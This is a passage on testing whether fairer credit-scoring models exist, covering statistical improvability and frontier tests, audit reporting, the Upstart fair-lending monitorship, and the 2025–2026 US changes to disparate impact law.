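Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, turn this separation into a formal statistical test. Their question is whether any model of a permitted type improves on the current one, which means meeting three conditions at once:

- accuracy in group A > (1 + Δ_A) × the current accuracy in group A
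- accuracy in group B > (1 + Δ_B) × the current accuracy in group B
- gap between the groups < (1 − Δ_F) × the current gap

The auditor chooses the three Δs in advance. If all three are zero, the test checks for an improvement of any size. If Δ_F is 0.5 and the others are zero, it checks whether the model more than halves the gap and is more accurate for both groups. Levelling down can't pass in either case, because accuracy has to improve for both groups. A negative Δ_A or Δ_B would allow some loss of accuracy.

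The null hypothesis is that no permitted model meets the three conditions, and the alternative is that at least one does. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the data at random into two halves.
2. Use one half to find a promising candidate, by any method.
3. Use the other half to test each condition. The auditor draws thousands of new samples from this half, with replacement, to see how much the results vary by chance. Each condition gets a p-value, which is small if chance alone would rarely produce such a favourable result. The candidate's overall p-value is the largest of the three, so it has to pass on every condition.
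4. Repeat with new random divisions and take the median p-value. Reject the null hypothesis if the median is below 2.5%.

Using the median makes it harder to cheat. Someone who wants to prove that a company's model is unfair could test one random division of the data, then quietly try others until one gives the desired result. If the results were independent, ten attempts would give a 40% chance of at least one p-value below 5%, even if no improvement existed. With the median of seven divisions, at least four p-values have to be below 2.5%. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the median is harder to manipulate with enough divisions, and that seven are enough if the results are independent. The results are correlated because all the divisions use the same people, so the proof doesn't guarantee that seven are enough, but the correlation also makes rerunning the test less useful to someone trying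 to cheat.

They applied the test to the hospital algorithm Obermeyer's team had studied, using data on 43,202 White and 5,582 Black patients. The algorithm enrols the 3% of patients with the highest scores in a care programme. Because the programme is meant for the sickest patients, accuracy for each group is the average number of active chronic illnesses its enrolled patients have in the following year. The gap is the difference between the two averages. A higher average for Black patients means that the enrolled Black patients were sicker than the enrolled White patients.

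The candidates were random forests trained to predict the number of chronic illnesses, without using race. These are the averages over seven random divisions:

| | Hospital's algorithm | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Illnesses per enrolled White patient | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Gap | 1.4 | 0.25 |

The median p-value was 0.0001, so improving both accuracy and fairness was almost certainly possible. The random forests cut the measured gap by about 82%. Auerbach and colleagues then repeated the test with stricter conditions and found that the data supported a reduction of up to 64% without any loss of accuracy for either group. The 64% figure is safer to quote because it allows for sampling error. The data also supported an accuracy gain of at most 9% for both groups with no increase in the gap.

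When the researchers measured accuracy by the cost of the enrolled patients' care instead of by their illnesses, they could no longer reject the null hypothesis. A hospital that could justify enrolling the costliest patients would therefore have a defence against this evidence.

Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that the current model is as fair as it can be. There may be too little data, or the search in step 2 may have missed a better model. The median protects against an accuser who wants to find an improvement, but not against a lender that would rather not find one and searches half-heartedly. An auditor should therefore read "no improvement found" together with a description of what the lender tried.

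A positive result also doesn't identify a particular model, since each division of the data produces its own candidate. Auerbach and colleagues recommend running the same search on all the data to get a model to deploy. Nobody will have tested that exact model, so the lender should check it on later applicants.

### Testing whether a model is on the frontier

*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) compares the current model with every possible decision rule that uses the same information about applicants, so the auditor doesn't have to find a better model first.

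Each rule is a point on a plot of the error rate in group A against the error rate in group B. A lender can also mix rules at random, so the achievable points form a convex region, with no holes or dents.

Suppose the current model has error rates of 22% in group A and 30% in group B, a gap of 8 points. A rule counts as an improvement if neither error rate nor the gap is higher and at least one of the three is lower. Error rates of 21% and 27% would be an improvement, with a gap of 6 points. If the rates were 15% and 28%, both groups would do better, but the rule would not count as an improvement because the gap would grow to 13 points.

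If the model is on the frontier, no improvement is achievable, and a straight line can separate the achievable points from the points that would be improvements. Otherwise, the two regions overlap and no such line exists. The null hypothesis is that the model is on the frontier. To test it, the auditor measures how far each region extends in every direction and looks for a direction in which the two only just touch. If they overlap in every direction by more than sampling error can explain, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

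To draw the achievable region, the auditor estimates how likely an approval or a refusal is to be a mistake for each kind of applicant in each group. These estimates determine the best rule for any weighting of the two groups, so the auditor doesn't have to train dozens of candidate models. But good estimates are hard to get when the records contain many features and few people. Auerbach and colleagues add that their own test accounts for limits such as a fixed number of places, which the frontier test does not.

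*Algorithm Design* (2026), a theory paper by Liang, Lu, Mu and Okumura, defines the frontier. A model on this frontier isn't necessarily a good one. As the example shows, a model can stay on it even if both groups could have lower error rates, as long as lowering them would widen the gap. The paper finds that making predictions worse for both groups to narrow the gap can be justified only if the inputs are "group skewed", which means that the same group has the lower error rate whether the developer picks the best rule for group A or the best rule for group B.

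Liu and Molinari also estimate how far a model is from the fairest point on the frontier, so a lender can see how much the model would have to change to reach it. A revised version, *Inference for an algorithmic fairness-accuracy frontier* (Molinari, 2025), applies the methods to hospital care programmes and finds alternatives that improve both fairness and accuracy.

### When some outcomes are missing

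Both tests assume the auditor knows every person's outcome, but lenders don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Liu and colleagues extended the frontier test to this problem, known as selective labels, in October 2026. They measure accuracy by error rates and fairness by the gap in selection rates.

To handle missing outcomes, they assume the worst for the alternative model, filling in each one so that the current model is right. If the alternative still makes fewer mistakes in both groups, it would do so whatever the true outcomes were.

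For example, suppose the current model and an alternative disagree about 100 people in group B. Outcomes are known for 80 of them, and the alternative is right about 60 and wrong about 20. Even if it is wrong about all 20 people without outcomes, it is right 60 times and the current model 40 times, so the alternative makes at least 20 more correct decisions for group B. If the models also disagreed about 50 more people without outcomes, the worst case would be 60 against 90, and the comparison would not show which model is better for group B.

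Liu and colleagues show how to find the rule with the largest guaranteed gain in accuracy for both groups, among all rules that don't widen the gap in selection rates. If no rule has a guaranteed gain, the current model might be on the frontier or well short of it, depending on the unobserved outcomes.

Auditors can reach firmer conclusions by assuming that outcomes are missing at random among applicants with the same recorded features. Like the method of Coston and colleagues, this approach works only if the lender based its decisions on information in the records.

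Neither version of the method suits a lender with a strict cut-off. The worst-case version needs some recorded repayments and some recorded defaults for every kind of applicant, and the missing-at-random version needs every kind of applicant to have had a real chance of a loan. A lender that never approves anyone with a score below 0.5 has no outcomes for those people. The researchers are still developing the software and have not yet published any applications of the method, so it isn't clear how often real data will produce a guaranteed improvement.

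### What the report should state

Readers can't tell how much of a small gap is luck unless the report describes the search. Suppose an auditor looks for an alternative to the lender's deployed Model 1, picks Model 7 and tests both on 2,000 new borrowers. With invented figures, the report might say:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| How the developer chose the audited model | Model 1 is the deployed model, which the developer picked for its accuracy |
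| Number of candidates | 40 alternatives, of which 31 were near-best |
| Rule for choosing, fixed in advance | Smallest gap in true positive rates among models within one percentage point of Model 1's accuracy |
| Range among near-best models | Gaps of 4 to 19 points on the search sample |
| Gap on the new borrowers | Model 1: 18.3 points (95% interval 12.8 to 23.9). Model 7: 9.0 points (3.6 to 14.4) |
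| Difference between the two gaps | 9.3 points (4.9 to 13.8) |
| True positive rates, A / B | Model 1: 83% / 65%. Model 7: 81% / 72% |
| False positive rates, A / B | Model 1: 25% / 10%. Model 7: 25% / 12% |
| Accuracy | Model 1: 80.0%. Model 7: 80.1% |

Model 7 had the smallest gap on the search sample, 4 points, but its gap on new borrowers was more than twice as large. It is still clearly fairer than Model 1. The improvement came from approving 28 more good borrowers in group B and 14 fewer in group A. Model 7 also approves 12 more people in group B who default. A report with only the 4-point gap would have omitted the larger gap on new borrowers and these changes within each group.

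Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested what happens when reports omit such details. The audit used US census data for four tasks, such as predicting income or employment, and compared an ordinary logistic regression with four methods for making it fairer. It covered race, sex, and the two combined. One of its selection rules was to discard any method more than one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary model, then pick the remaining one with the smallest gap in error rates. Ties went to the more accurate method, then to the first in alphabetical order.

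The tolerance belongs in the report because it can change which results count. Setting separate thresholds for each group often narrowed the gap by race or by sex, but in 94.2% of those cases it either widened the gap for combined groups, such as Black women, or lowered the worst-off group's accuracy. Only 1.7% of the cases were within the one-point tolerance, so the auditor would have rejected nearly all of them. Among the cases within the tolerance, 61.7% made things worse for combined groups, compared with 55.0% when the ordinary model was simply retrained with a new seed, a difference within the margin of error.

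Separate thresholds lowered accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, far more than Cruz and Hardt's results suggest. One reason is that Tomar chose the thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the positive and negative classes. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The method also aimed for equal error rates across many groups, some of them small, while Cruz and Hardt allowed a gap between groups.

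Tomar proposes that every audit report should contain nine items. Several match the table above, and New York's Local Law 144 already requires some of the others, such as results for combined groups and the number of people whose group is unknown. Tomar knows of no existing standard that includes these three:

- which candidates make identical predictions, so that a change of name doesn't look like a change of model
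- how much each result changes when the auditor reruns the audit with complete data
- which group is worst off, and how often that changes between runs

The last item is necessary because the worst-off of many groups tends to look worse off than it is, for the same reason that the fairest of many models looks fairer than it is. With separate thresholds, the hardest-hit combined group typically lost 7.6 points more accuracy than the whole population. But when Tomar compared two runs of the ordinary model that differed only in the random seed, the same calculation gave 5.6 points.

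### Incomplete data on groups

Many organisations don't know everyone's race or sex. To test the effect of this, Tomar hid some of the group labels from the methods that use them and checked whether the audit's recommended method changed. It changed 37.3% of the time across all the tests, which used four selection rules. The figure was 20.1% when 80% of the labels were available and 43.4% when only 10% were.

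Audits also seem unreliable when no labels are missing. When Tomar reran the audit with complete labels and a new seed, the recommendation changed 53.8% of the time. This isn't quite a fair comparison with hiding labels, because a rerun also drew a new sample of people, while hiding labels left the sample unchanged. Still, an audit that recommends a different method in about half of its reruns gives little reason to prefer the one it happened to pick. Many of the changes were between methods with almost the same gap. Only 18.1% of the comparisons with missing labels had a change of recommendation where each winner led by at least one point.

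With no group labels, the recommendation changed 60.2% of the time, more often than in the reruns. This was an artefact. Two of the methods do nothing without group labels, so their predictions were identical to the ordinary model's, and alphabetical order decided the winner. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the figure fell to 43.7%.

The experiment probably understates the problem for real audits, because Tomar hid labels only from the methods and measured the gaps with the complete labels. A real auditor would have to measure the gaps with incomplete labels too. If half the labels are missing at random, the standard error of the gap grows by about 40%. If people who were refused are less willing to state their group, the measured gap will be wrong. Among the new borrowers in the example, Model 1 approves 260 of the 400 good borrowers in group B and refuses 140. If only half of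 those 140 state their group and everyone else does, the measured true positive rate in group B rises from 65% to 79%, and Model 1's gap appears to be less than 5 points instead of 18.

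## How much accuracy a fairer alternative may lose: law and practice in US lending

An auditor can measure how much accuracy a fairer model loses, but whether a lender has to accept the loss is a legal question. In the United States, people have mostly argued about it under disparate impact law, which prohibits some practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody meant to discriminate. Courts and regulators never settled on a number for how much accuracy a lender must give up. In April 2026, the main federal regulator of consumer lending decided that the country's general credit discrimination law doesn't cover disparate impact.

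### The three steps of a disparate impact case

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) applies to all lending, and the Fair Housing Act applies to housing, including mortgages. The lawyers who monitored the lending platform Upstart set out the traditional test in Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022):

1. Does the model have a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group?
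2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, is there a less discriminatory alternative that still serves that need?

In court, the claimant has to prove the first and third points and the lender has to prove the second.

The invented lender's Model 1 approves 60% of group A and 32% of group B, a gap that would easily satisfy the first step. Predicting who will repay is usually a legitimate need, so the lender would probably succeed at the second. The case then depends on the third step, where the claimant needs an alternative such as Model 2, so an audit of Model 1 alone does not help.

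Lenders sometimes want to adjust for credit history at the first step, so that the auditor compares only applicants with similar records. Relman Colfax advises against this for automated models. Credit history may be a legitimate criterion, but another criterion might predict repayment just as well with a smaller disparity. An auditor who adjusts for credit history has assumed that no such alternative exists.

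Officials have given several descriptions of how well the alternative must perform. Until 2026, the test in the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements ECOA, was whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. Bank examiners' procedures used the phrase "approximately equally effective". The housing department decided in 2013 that the alternative only had to serve the lender's interests, and refused to require equal effectiveness. Some courts do require it, though one of them took "equally effective" to mean comparable, not identical.

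### Who should look for the alternative

The claimant will struggle to find an alternative because the lender has the data and the model. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that the lender should search for one. They reason that when many models are about equally accurate, which is called model multiplicity, a fairer one will almost always exist, but a developer who doesn't look for it is unlikely to find it. Under their proposal, the search would become part of the lender's defence at the second step, because a lender couldn't call its model necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity.

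"Almost always" may be too strong. In San Jose, Lamba and colleagues found no fairer model among those they had trained, although separate thresholds did reduce the disparity. But the argument for a duty to search requires only that a lender has a good chance of finding a fairer model and can search much more cheaply than anyone else.

The main objection to a duty to search is that a lender can never know whether it has complied, because a claimant can always say it should have trained one more model. The usual reply is that the search has to be reasonable, not exhaustive. Federal examiners applied the duty this way when they told lenders to match their searches to their size and risk. A lender can also use a stopping rule like the one Hays and colleagues propose to decide when another model is no longer worth training. But that rule covers only one training recipe at a time, so a judge would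 still have to decide how many recipes a reasonable lender tries.

### Upstart and its monitor

The most detailed public record of such a search comes from Upstart, whose model helps banks and investors decide which personal loans to make and at what price. The model uses information about applicants' education, and in 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, warned that this could disadvantage people of colour. That December, the groups and Upstart agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. It published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*.

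The monitor started a search for alternatives whenever a group's approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's and the difference was statistically significant. This is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The monitor reasoned that changing a credit model and measuring the effect is fairly easy, whereas finding out whether an alternative hiring test would work is much harder.

Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of White applicants' rate in early 2021 and again in early 2022. The published reports leave out the exact ratios to protect confidential business information. Women were also approved less often than men, but their approval rate was more than 90% of men's. The monitor found no differences in loan prices that exceeded its limits.

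In a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge" resulting from decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores. That inequity may well explain part of the gap, but the data can't explain all of it if another model trained on the same data has a smaller gap.

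The monitor's team tried many combinations of Upstart's input variables and model settings, looking for models with a smaller disparity and similar performance. It would not recommend a model that created a new disparity for another group, or significantly worsened an existing one, if that group's ratio fell below 90%. With this threshold, a trivial change for one group doesn't rule out a large improvement for another. In the monitor's hypothetical example, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 68% to 88% and lowers the ratio for women from 99% to 98%. If any decline were enough to reject a model, the one-point drop for women would prevent the 20-point improvement for Black applicants.

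The two candidates that matter most are the monitor's Models 2 and 4, called Alternative 2 and Alternative 4 here to avoid confusion with the invented lender's models. Both raised approval rates for Black applicants. Alternative 4 did more, bringing every group's ratio to at least 90%.

| Change from Upstart's existing model | Alternative 2 | Alternative 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
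| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Expected annual return for investors | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

The error measure combines mistakes about who will default with mistakes about who will repay early, which also costs investors money. Its definition is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large a fraction of the total error 4.8 points is. At predicting default alone, Alternative 2 was practically indistinguishable from the existing model. Alternative 4 caught fewer of the people who defaulted, but a larger share of those it flagged did default.

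The monitor would probably have recommended Alternative 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. The monitor therefore asked Upstart to apply the same method to future models.

### The dispute over 4.8 points

Upstart accepted nearly all the monitor's recommendations, including the 90% trigger, but not the monitor's rule for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough. The two sides never resolved this disagreement, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 with Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

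Under its rule, the monitor first estimates how uncertain the existing model's performance is. Its team divided past borrowers into five equal parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. The standard error of the average prediction error was 10 points. If Upstart had repeated the exercise with different borrowers, the average would have had about a 68% chance of being within 10 points of the original figure and a 95% chance of being within 20.

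The monitor argued that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it deployed the model. A court could therefore decide that any alternative within the range serves the business equally well. The monitor chose the narrower range of 10 points because an alternative has its own uncertainty and a wider range would be harder to defend. Alternative 2 fell within this range, but Alternative 4 didn't. Upstart normally tests with at least 15 parts, which would have cut the range to about 5 points and left Alternative 2 barely within it.

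Upstart compares two models by testing both on the same borrowers, taking the difference in error each time, and checking whether the average difference could be due to chance. It objected that the monitor's method would allow models that were measurably worse. Upstart also said that it differed from an ordinary bank because it depends on money from lenders and investors who care a great deal about accurate predictions. Nat Hoopes, its head of public policy, told American Banker that bank regulators had shown no sign of being comfortable with less accurate predictions of default, and recalled the subprime mortgage crisis.

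The monitor argued that a difference in accuracy can be statistically significant and still too small to matter, without claiming that Alternative 2 was equally accurate on Upstart's measure. To test its argument, it trained an ordinary model and a fairer one on loans made before December 2018. On held-out loans from the same period, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans made in early 2019, the gap was 0.4 points, and the fairer model did better on two of the five parts of that sample.

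This supports the monitor only weakly, because the test covered one quarter and used a simplified version of Upstart's model. The monitor had also used data up to 2021 to decide which variables to remove, so the fairer model benefited indirectly from information about the loans in the test. Still, one would expect the existing model's lead to shrink, because it ranked first on one particular measure and a top-ranked model's lead is usually partly luck.

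The estimated 3.6% loss in profit is also uncertain, because the monitor had to assume that the existing model's predictions were exactly right. On that assumption, any other model is wrong wherever its predictions differ. The monitor had evidence that the existing model overestimated defaults, and none of the data showed how rejected applicants would have repaid. The true loss could be smaller, but nobody has measured it.

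More generally, the monitor warns persuasively that a lender will rarely adopt a fairer model if it demands an equal accuracy score, however thorough its search. Developers optimise the existing model for a particular measure of accuracy, so a fairer one will usually score at least slightly worse on that measure. Stephen Hayes, who led the firm's work, told American Banker that lenders are probably fooling themselves if they think half a percentage point on such a measure separates profit from loss.

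In a joint press release, Upstart (2024) said that its own approach achieved the same fairness objectives. It had developed a technique that uses a second model to look for disparities in the first and help reduce them. Because of the cost, it planned to use this technique mainly when a group's approval ratio fell below 80%, and a more traditional search when the ratio was between 80% and 90%. The monitor didn't check how well the new technique worked.

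### What size of loss is defensible

Both sides used a statistical test to answer what is partly a business question. To see the problem, suppose a lender tests its existing model and a fairer one on 17,800 past borrowers. The existing model is 80% accurate, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The models disagree on 202 borrowers. The existing model is correct for 119 of these and the fairer one for 83. The fairer model makes 36 fewer correct decisions, a loss of 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.36.

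The fairer model would fail a direct comparison like Upstart's, because the loss is statistically significant. It would pass the monitor's rule, because the loss of 0.2 points is less than the standard error of 0.3. But if the lender had nine times as many borrowers with the same pattern, the standard error would fall to 0.1 points and the model would fail the monitor's rule too, even though the lender's business needs had not changed. With enough data, a model with almost any loss in accuracy would fail both rules.

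Medical researchers have a better method for testing whether a cheaper or safer drug works nearly as well as the standard one. They first decide how large a loss of effectiveness would matter, then check whether the whole interval for the measured loss is below that margin. If the lender had set a margin of 0.5 points before its search, the fairer model would have passed with either sample, because the upper end of the interval is only 0.36.

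The lender still has to justify the margin. Financial institutions use several conventions, according to Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*:

- The alternative is within one or two percentage points of the existing model on the chosen measure.
- It is within the existing model's confidence interval, as in the monitor's rule.
- It is less accurate than the existing model but better than an earlier version the institution used.

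Few institutions apply these as rigid rules. Relman Colfax adds that some lenders allow a 5% decline in a standard measure of how well scores separate people who default from people who repay. If the existing model scores 40 on that measure, an alternative could score as low as 38. These lenders often take the figure from their own monitoring, where a smaller decline doesn't lead them to rebuild a model.

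This is the best kind of evidence because it shows what the lender treats as important. A lender that ignores a 5% decline in accuracy when rebuilding its model would be expensive will struggle to convince a court that a 2% decline is intolerable when the alternative is fairer. However, a lender may tolerate a decline for a few months before it retrains, while an alternative would start out less accurate and could then decline further. A monitoring threshold is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the acceptable loss than as a loss the lender must automatically accept.

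The same reasoning only partly helps the monitor in Upstart's case. Upstart usually replaced its model only if the new one reduced the error by at least 1 point, because smaller gains didn't justify an update. That suggests a tolerance of about 1 point, well below the 4.8 points that Alternative 2 needed.

The margin of loss allowed for a fairer model is more convincing when stated in money than in accuracy. If a default costs the invented lender five times as much as a missed good loan, Model 2's mistakes cost about 8% more than Model 1's, although the two models are equally accurate. Model 2 would therefore pass a rule that allows no loss of accuracy, and no one would notice the extra cost. A margin of one or two percentage points of accuracy is a reasonable starting point, but it is a convention, and the lender should check how many more defaults and missed good loans it could lead to.

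### What federal examiners found before they stopped looking

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises large lenders and can inspect models that outsiders never see. Its *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes recent inspections of credit card companies. Examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants had worse outcomes than White applicants in both approvals and pricing, and traced part of the difference to credit scoring models.

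The examiners then built their own alternatives with freely available software for reducing disparities. They kept the company's type of algorithm and lending strategy, so the comparison didn't depend on redesigning the business. For most of the models they reviewed, they found potential alternatives that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

This evidence is important because the models were in real use and the examiners had access to the companies' data. But the CFPB didn't publish the number of models, the size of the improvements or what it counted as comparable. It also uses the plural "institutions" even when a finding concerns only one, to protect the companies' identities, so "most" could mean most of only a few models.

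Examiners told the card companies to search for alternatives, document the business need each model serves, and set standards for judging whether an alternative meets it. At car lenders, they found models with more than a thousand input variables. The lenders kept any variable that seemed to add to accuracy, without checking how much it added or whether a less discriminatory variable could replace it.

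The policy changed within months, when President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The CFPB announced in its *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024* that it would no longer use disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. It had closed the parts of open examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact, and terminated existing orders that relied on it. It now concentrates on direct evidence of intentional racial discrimination with identified victims.

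Because of the reversal, the CFPB no longer asks lenders to make the comparison, so it is unlikely to produce more findings of this kind while the policy lasts. The reversal doesn't cast doubt on what the examiners measured.

### The law in late 2026

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB went further and changed Regulation B itself. The agency's page on *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the new rule removes the "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact, and states that ECOA doesn't recognise this kind of liability. The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account by the consumer advocacy group NCLC. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* quotes the CFPB's current view that its earlier reading was "not the best interpretation of ECOA".

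The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that courts may not agree with it (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second lawsuit against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

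Mortgage lenders have a separate reason to keep comparing models. The CFPB's rule concerns ECOA, but the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. The Court has never decided whether ECOA allows them.

States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had used the default rate at an applicant's college in a way that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest agreed to set up a system of fair lending testing. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

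New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion, not lending. It requires a bias audit of only the tool in use, with no comparison to other models, and sets no pass mark. An employer can therefore comply without anyone looking for an alternative.

### Legal limits on using group membership

With narrow exceptions, a lender that wants a fairer model can't use race or any other protected characteristic as an input, because that is disparate treatment, which remains illegal under the new federal rule. Setting separate thresholds for each group also risks being disparate treatment. The lender also can't use a close proxy, which is a variable that helps predict repayment solely or largely because it reveals an applicant's group.

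Upstart's monitor found variables that predicted whether a borrower was 62 or older. It didn't treat them as proxies for age because it didn't find that they helped to predict repayment mainly for that reason. Lenders often reduce the risk by capping such variables. If a lender treats every account open for more than ten years as ten years old, the model can't use account age to tell a 45-year-old from a 70-year-old.

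The monitor used race to search for alternatives. Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know applicants' race, so it used estimates based on surnames and neighbourhoods. If an applicant had a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being White, the analysis counted half of that person in each group. The monitor used the estimates to find which combinations of variables reduced the disparity, but the alternative models didn't take race as an input and applied the same rule to every applicant.

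This has been the most practical approach for a lender, but it is under legal pressure. The Mortgage Bankers Association argues that New Jersey's rule pushes lenders into race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. A court that accepted a broad version of this argument might also object to choosing a model because of its effect on racial groups. A lender has a stronger position if it can show that the chosen model is also at least as accurate, because it then has a reason for the choice unrelated to race.

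The 2026 rule has made one of the exceptions much narrower. ECOA allows "special purpose credit programs" for disadvantaged groups, but lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. Upstart offered to create one of these programs during its dispute with the monitor, with lower interest rates for applicants from certain neighbourhoods, but the monitor and the advocacy groups declined to collaborate on it.

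### Unfair-practices law as another route

Consumer protection law offers another way to challenge a lender's choice of model. Federal law prohibits "unfair" practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Gillis and colleagues compare this test with disparate impact and argue that the two should be treated as separate tests.

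The tests differ in how they treat a loss of accuracy. Under disparate impact, Gillis and colleagues accept any fairer model whose loss of accuracy is within a fixed tolerance. Under unfair-practices law, they weigh the loss against the reduction in disparity, so a larger loss is acceptable if disparity falls enough. They try several ratios, from one to four points of disparity for each point of accuracy.

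Suppose the invented lender has deployed Model 5, which is 81% accurate and has a 14-point gap in true positive rates. Model 8, a new model, is 80.2% accurate and has a 13.5-point gap.

| Alternative | Accuracy lost (points) | Gap reduced (points) | Within a tolerance of 2 points? | Gap falls at least twice as much as accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 1 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Model 4 | 4 | 12 | No | Yes |
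| Model 8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes | No |

Model 2 passes both tests, and would pass even at four to one. Model 4 qualifies only under the unfair-practices test. Model 8 qualifies only under the fixed tolerance, although switching to it would benefit hardly anyone in group B.

A dominated model is the easiest to challenge under either test. If the lender had deployed Model 1 instead of Model 2, which is fairer and equally accurate, it would have no accuracy benefit to weigh against the harm to group B. The lender could still defend its choice by showing that Model 2 costs more in defaults, so the comparison should include more than accuracy.

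Gillis and colleagues tried both tests on data about income, German borrowers and Boston mortgages. They trained five types of model with different features and settings, with and without methods for reducing disparities. They kept the most accurate models from each search, then dropped any whose accuracy was more than 10% below the best, which left between 250 and 464 models per dataset. Different models passed the two tests on all three datasets. On the German data, some models almost eliminated the gap in approval rates but lost 4.5% in accuracy. That loss exceeded the fixed tolerance but was acceptable under the exchange rates.

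Only the mortgage experiment started from a dominated model, and one alternative there was both more accurate and fairer. Gillis and colleagues deliberately chose a dominated model, so the result doesn't show how often real lenders deploy such models. They also compared all the models on a single set of test data, so some of the best-looking alternatives probably did better partly by luck.

Federal agencies are unlikely to take up the idea soon. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used unfair-practices law against discrimination by a car dealer in 2022, but one commissioner objected that the statute isn't an antidiscrimination law. The CFPB adopted a similar approach that year, but a federal court struck it down in 2023 and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. In August 2026, the FTC stopped enforcing disparate impact claims under antidiscrimination law (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and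 others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

States have more room to try this because all fifty have their own laws against unfair or deceptive practices, and their attorneys general can also enforce the federal ban that covers financial companies. But seven states exempt most lenders from their versions of these laws. No regulator has said how much accuracy a lender should give up for a given reduction in disparity.
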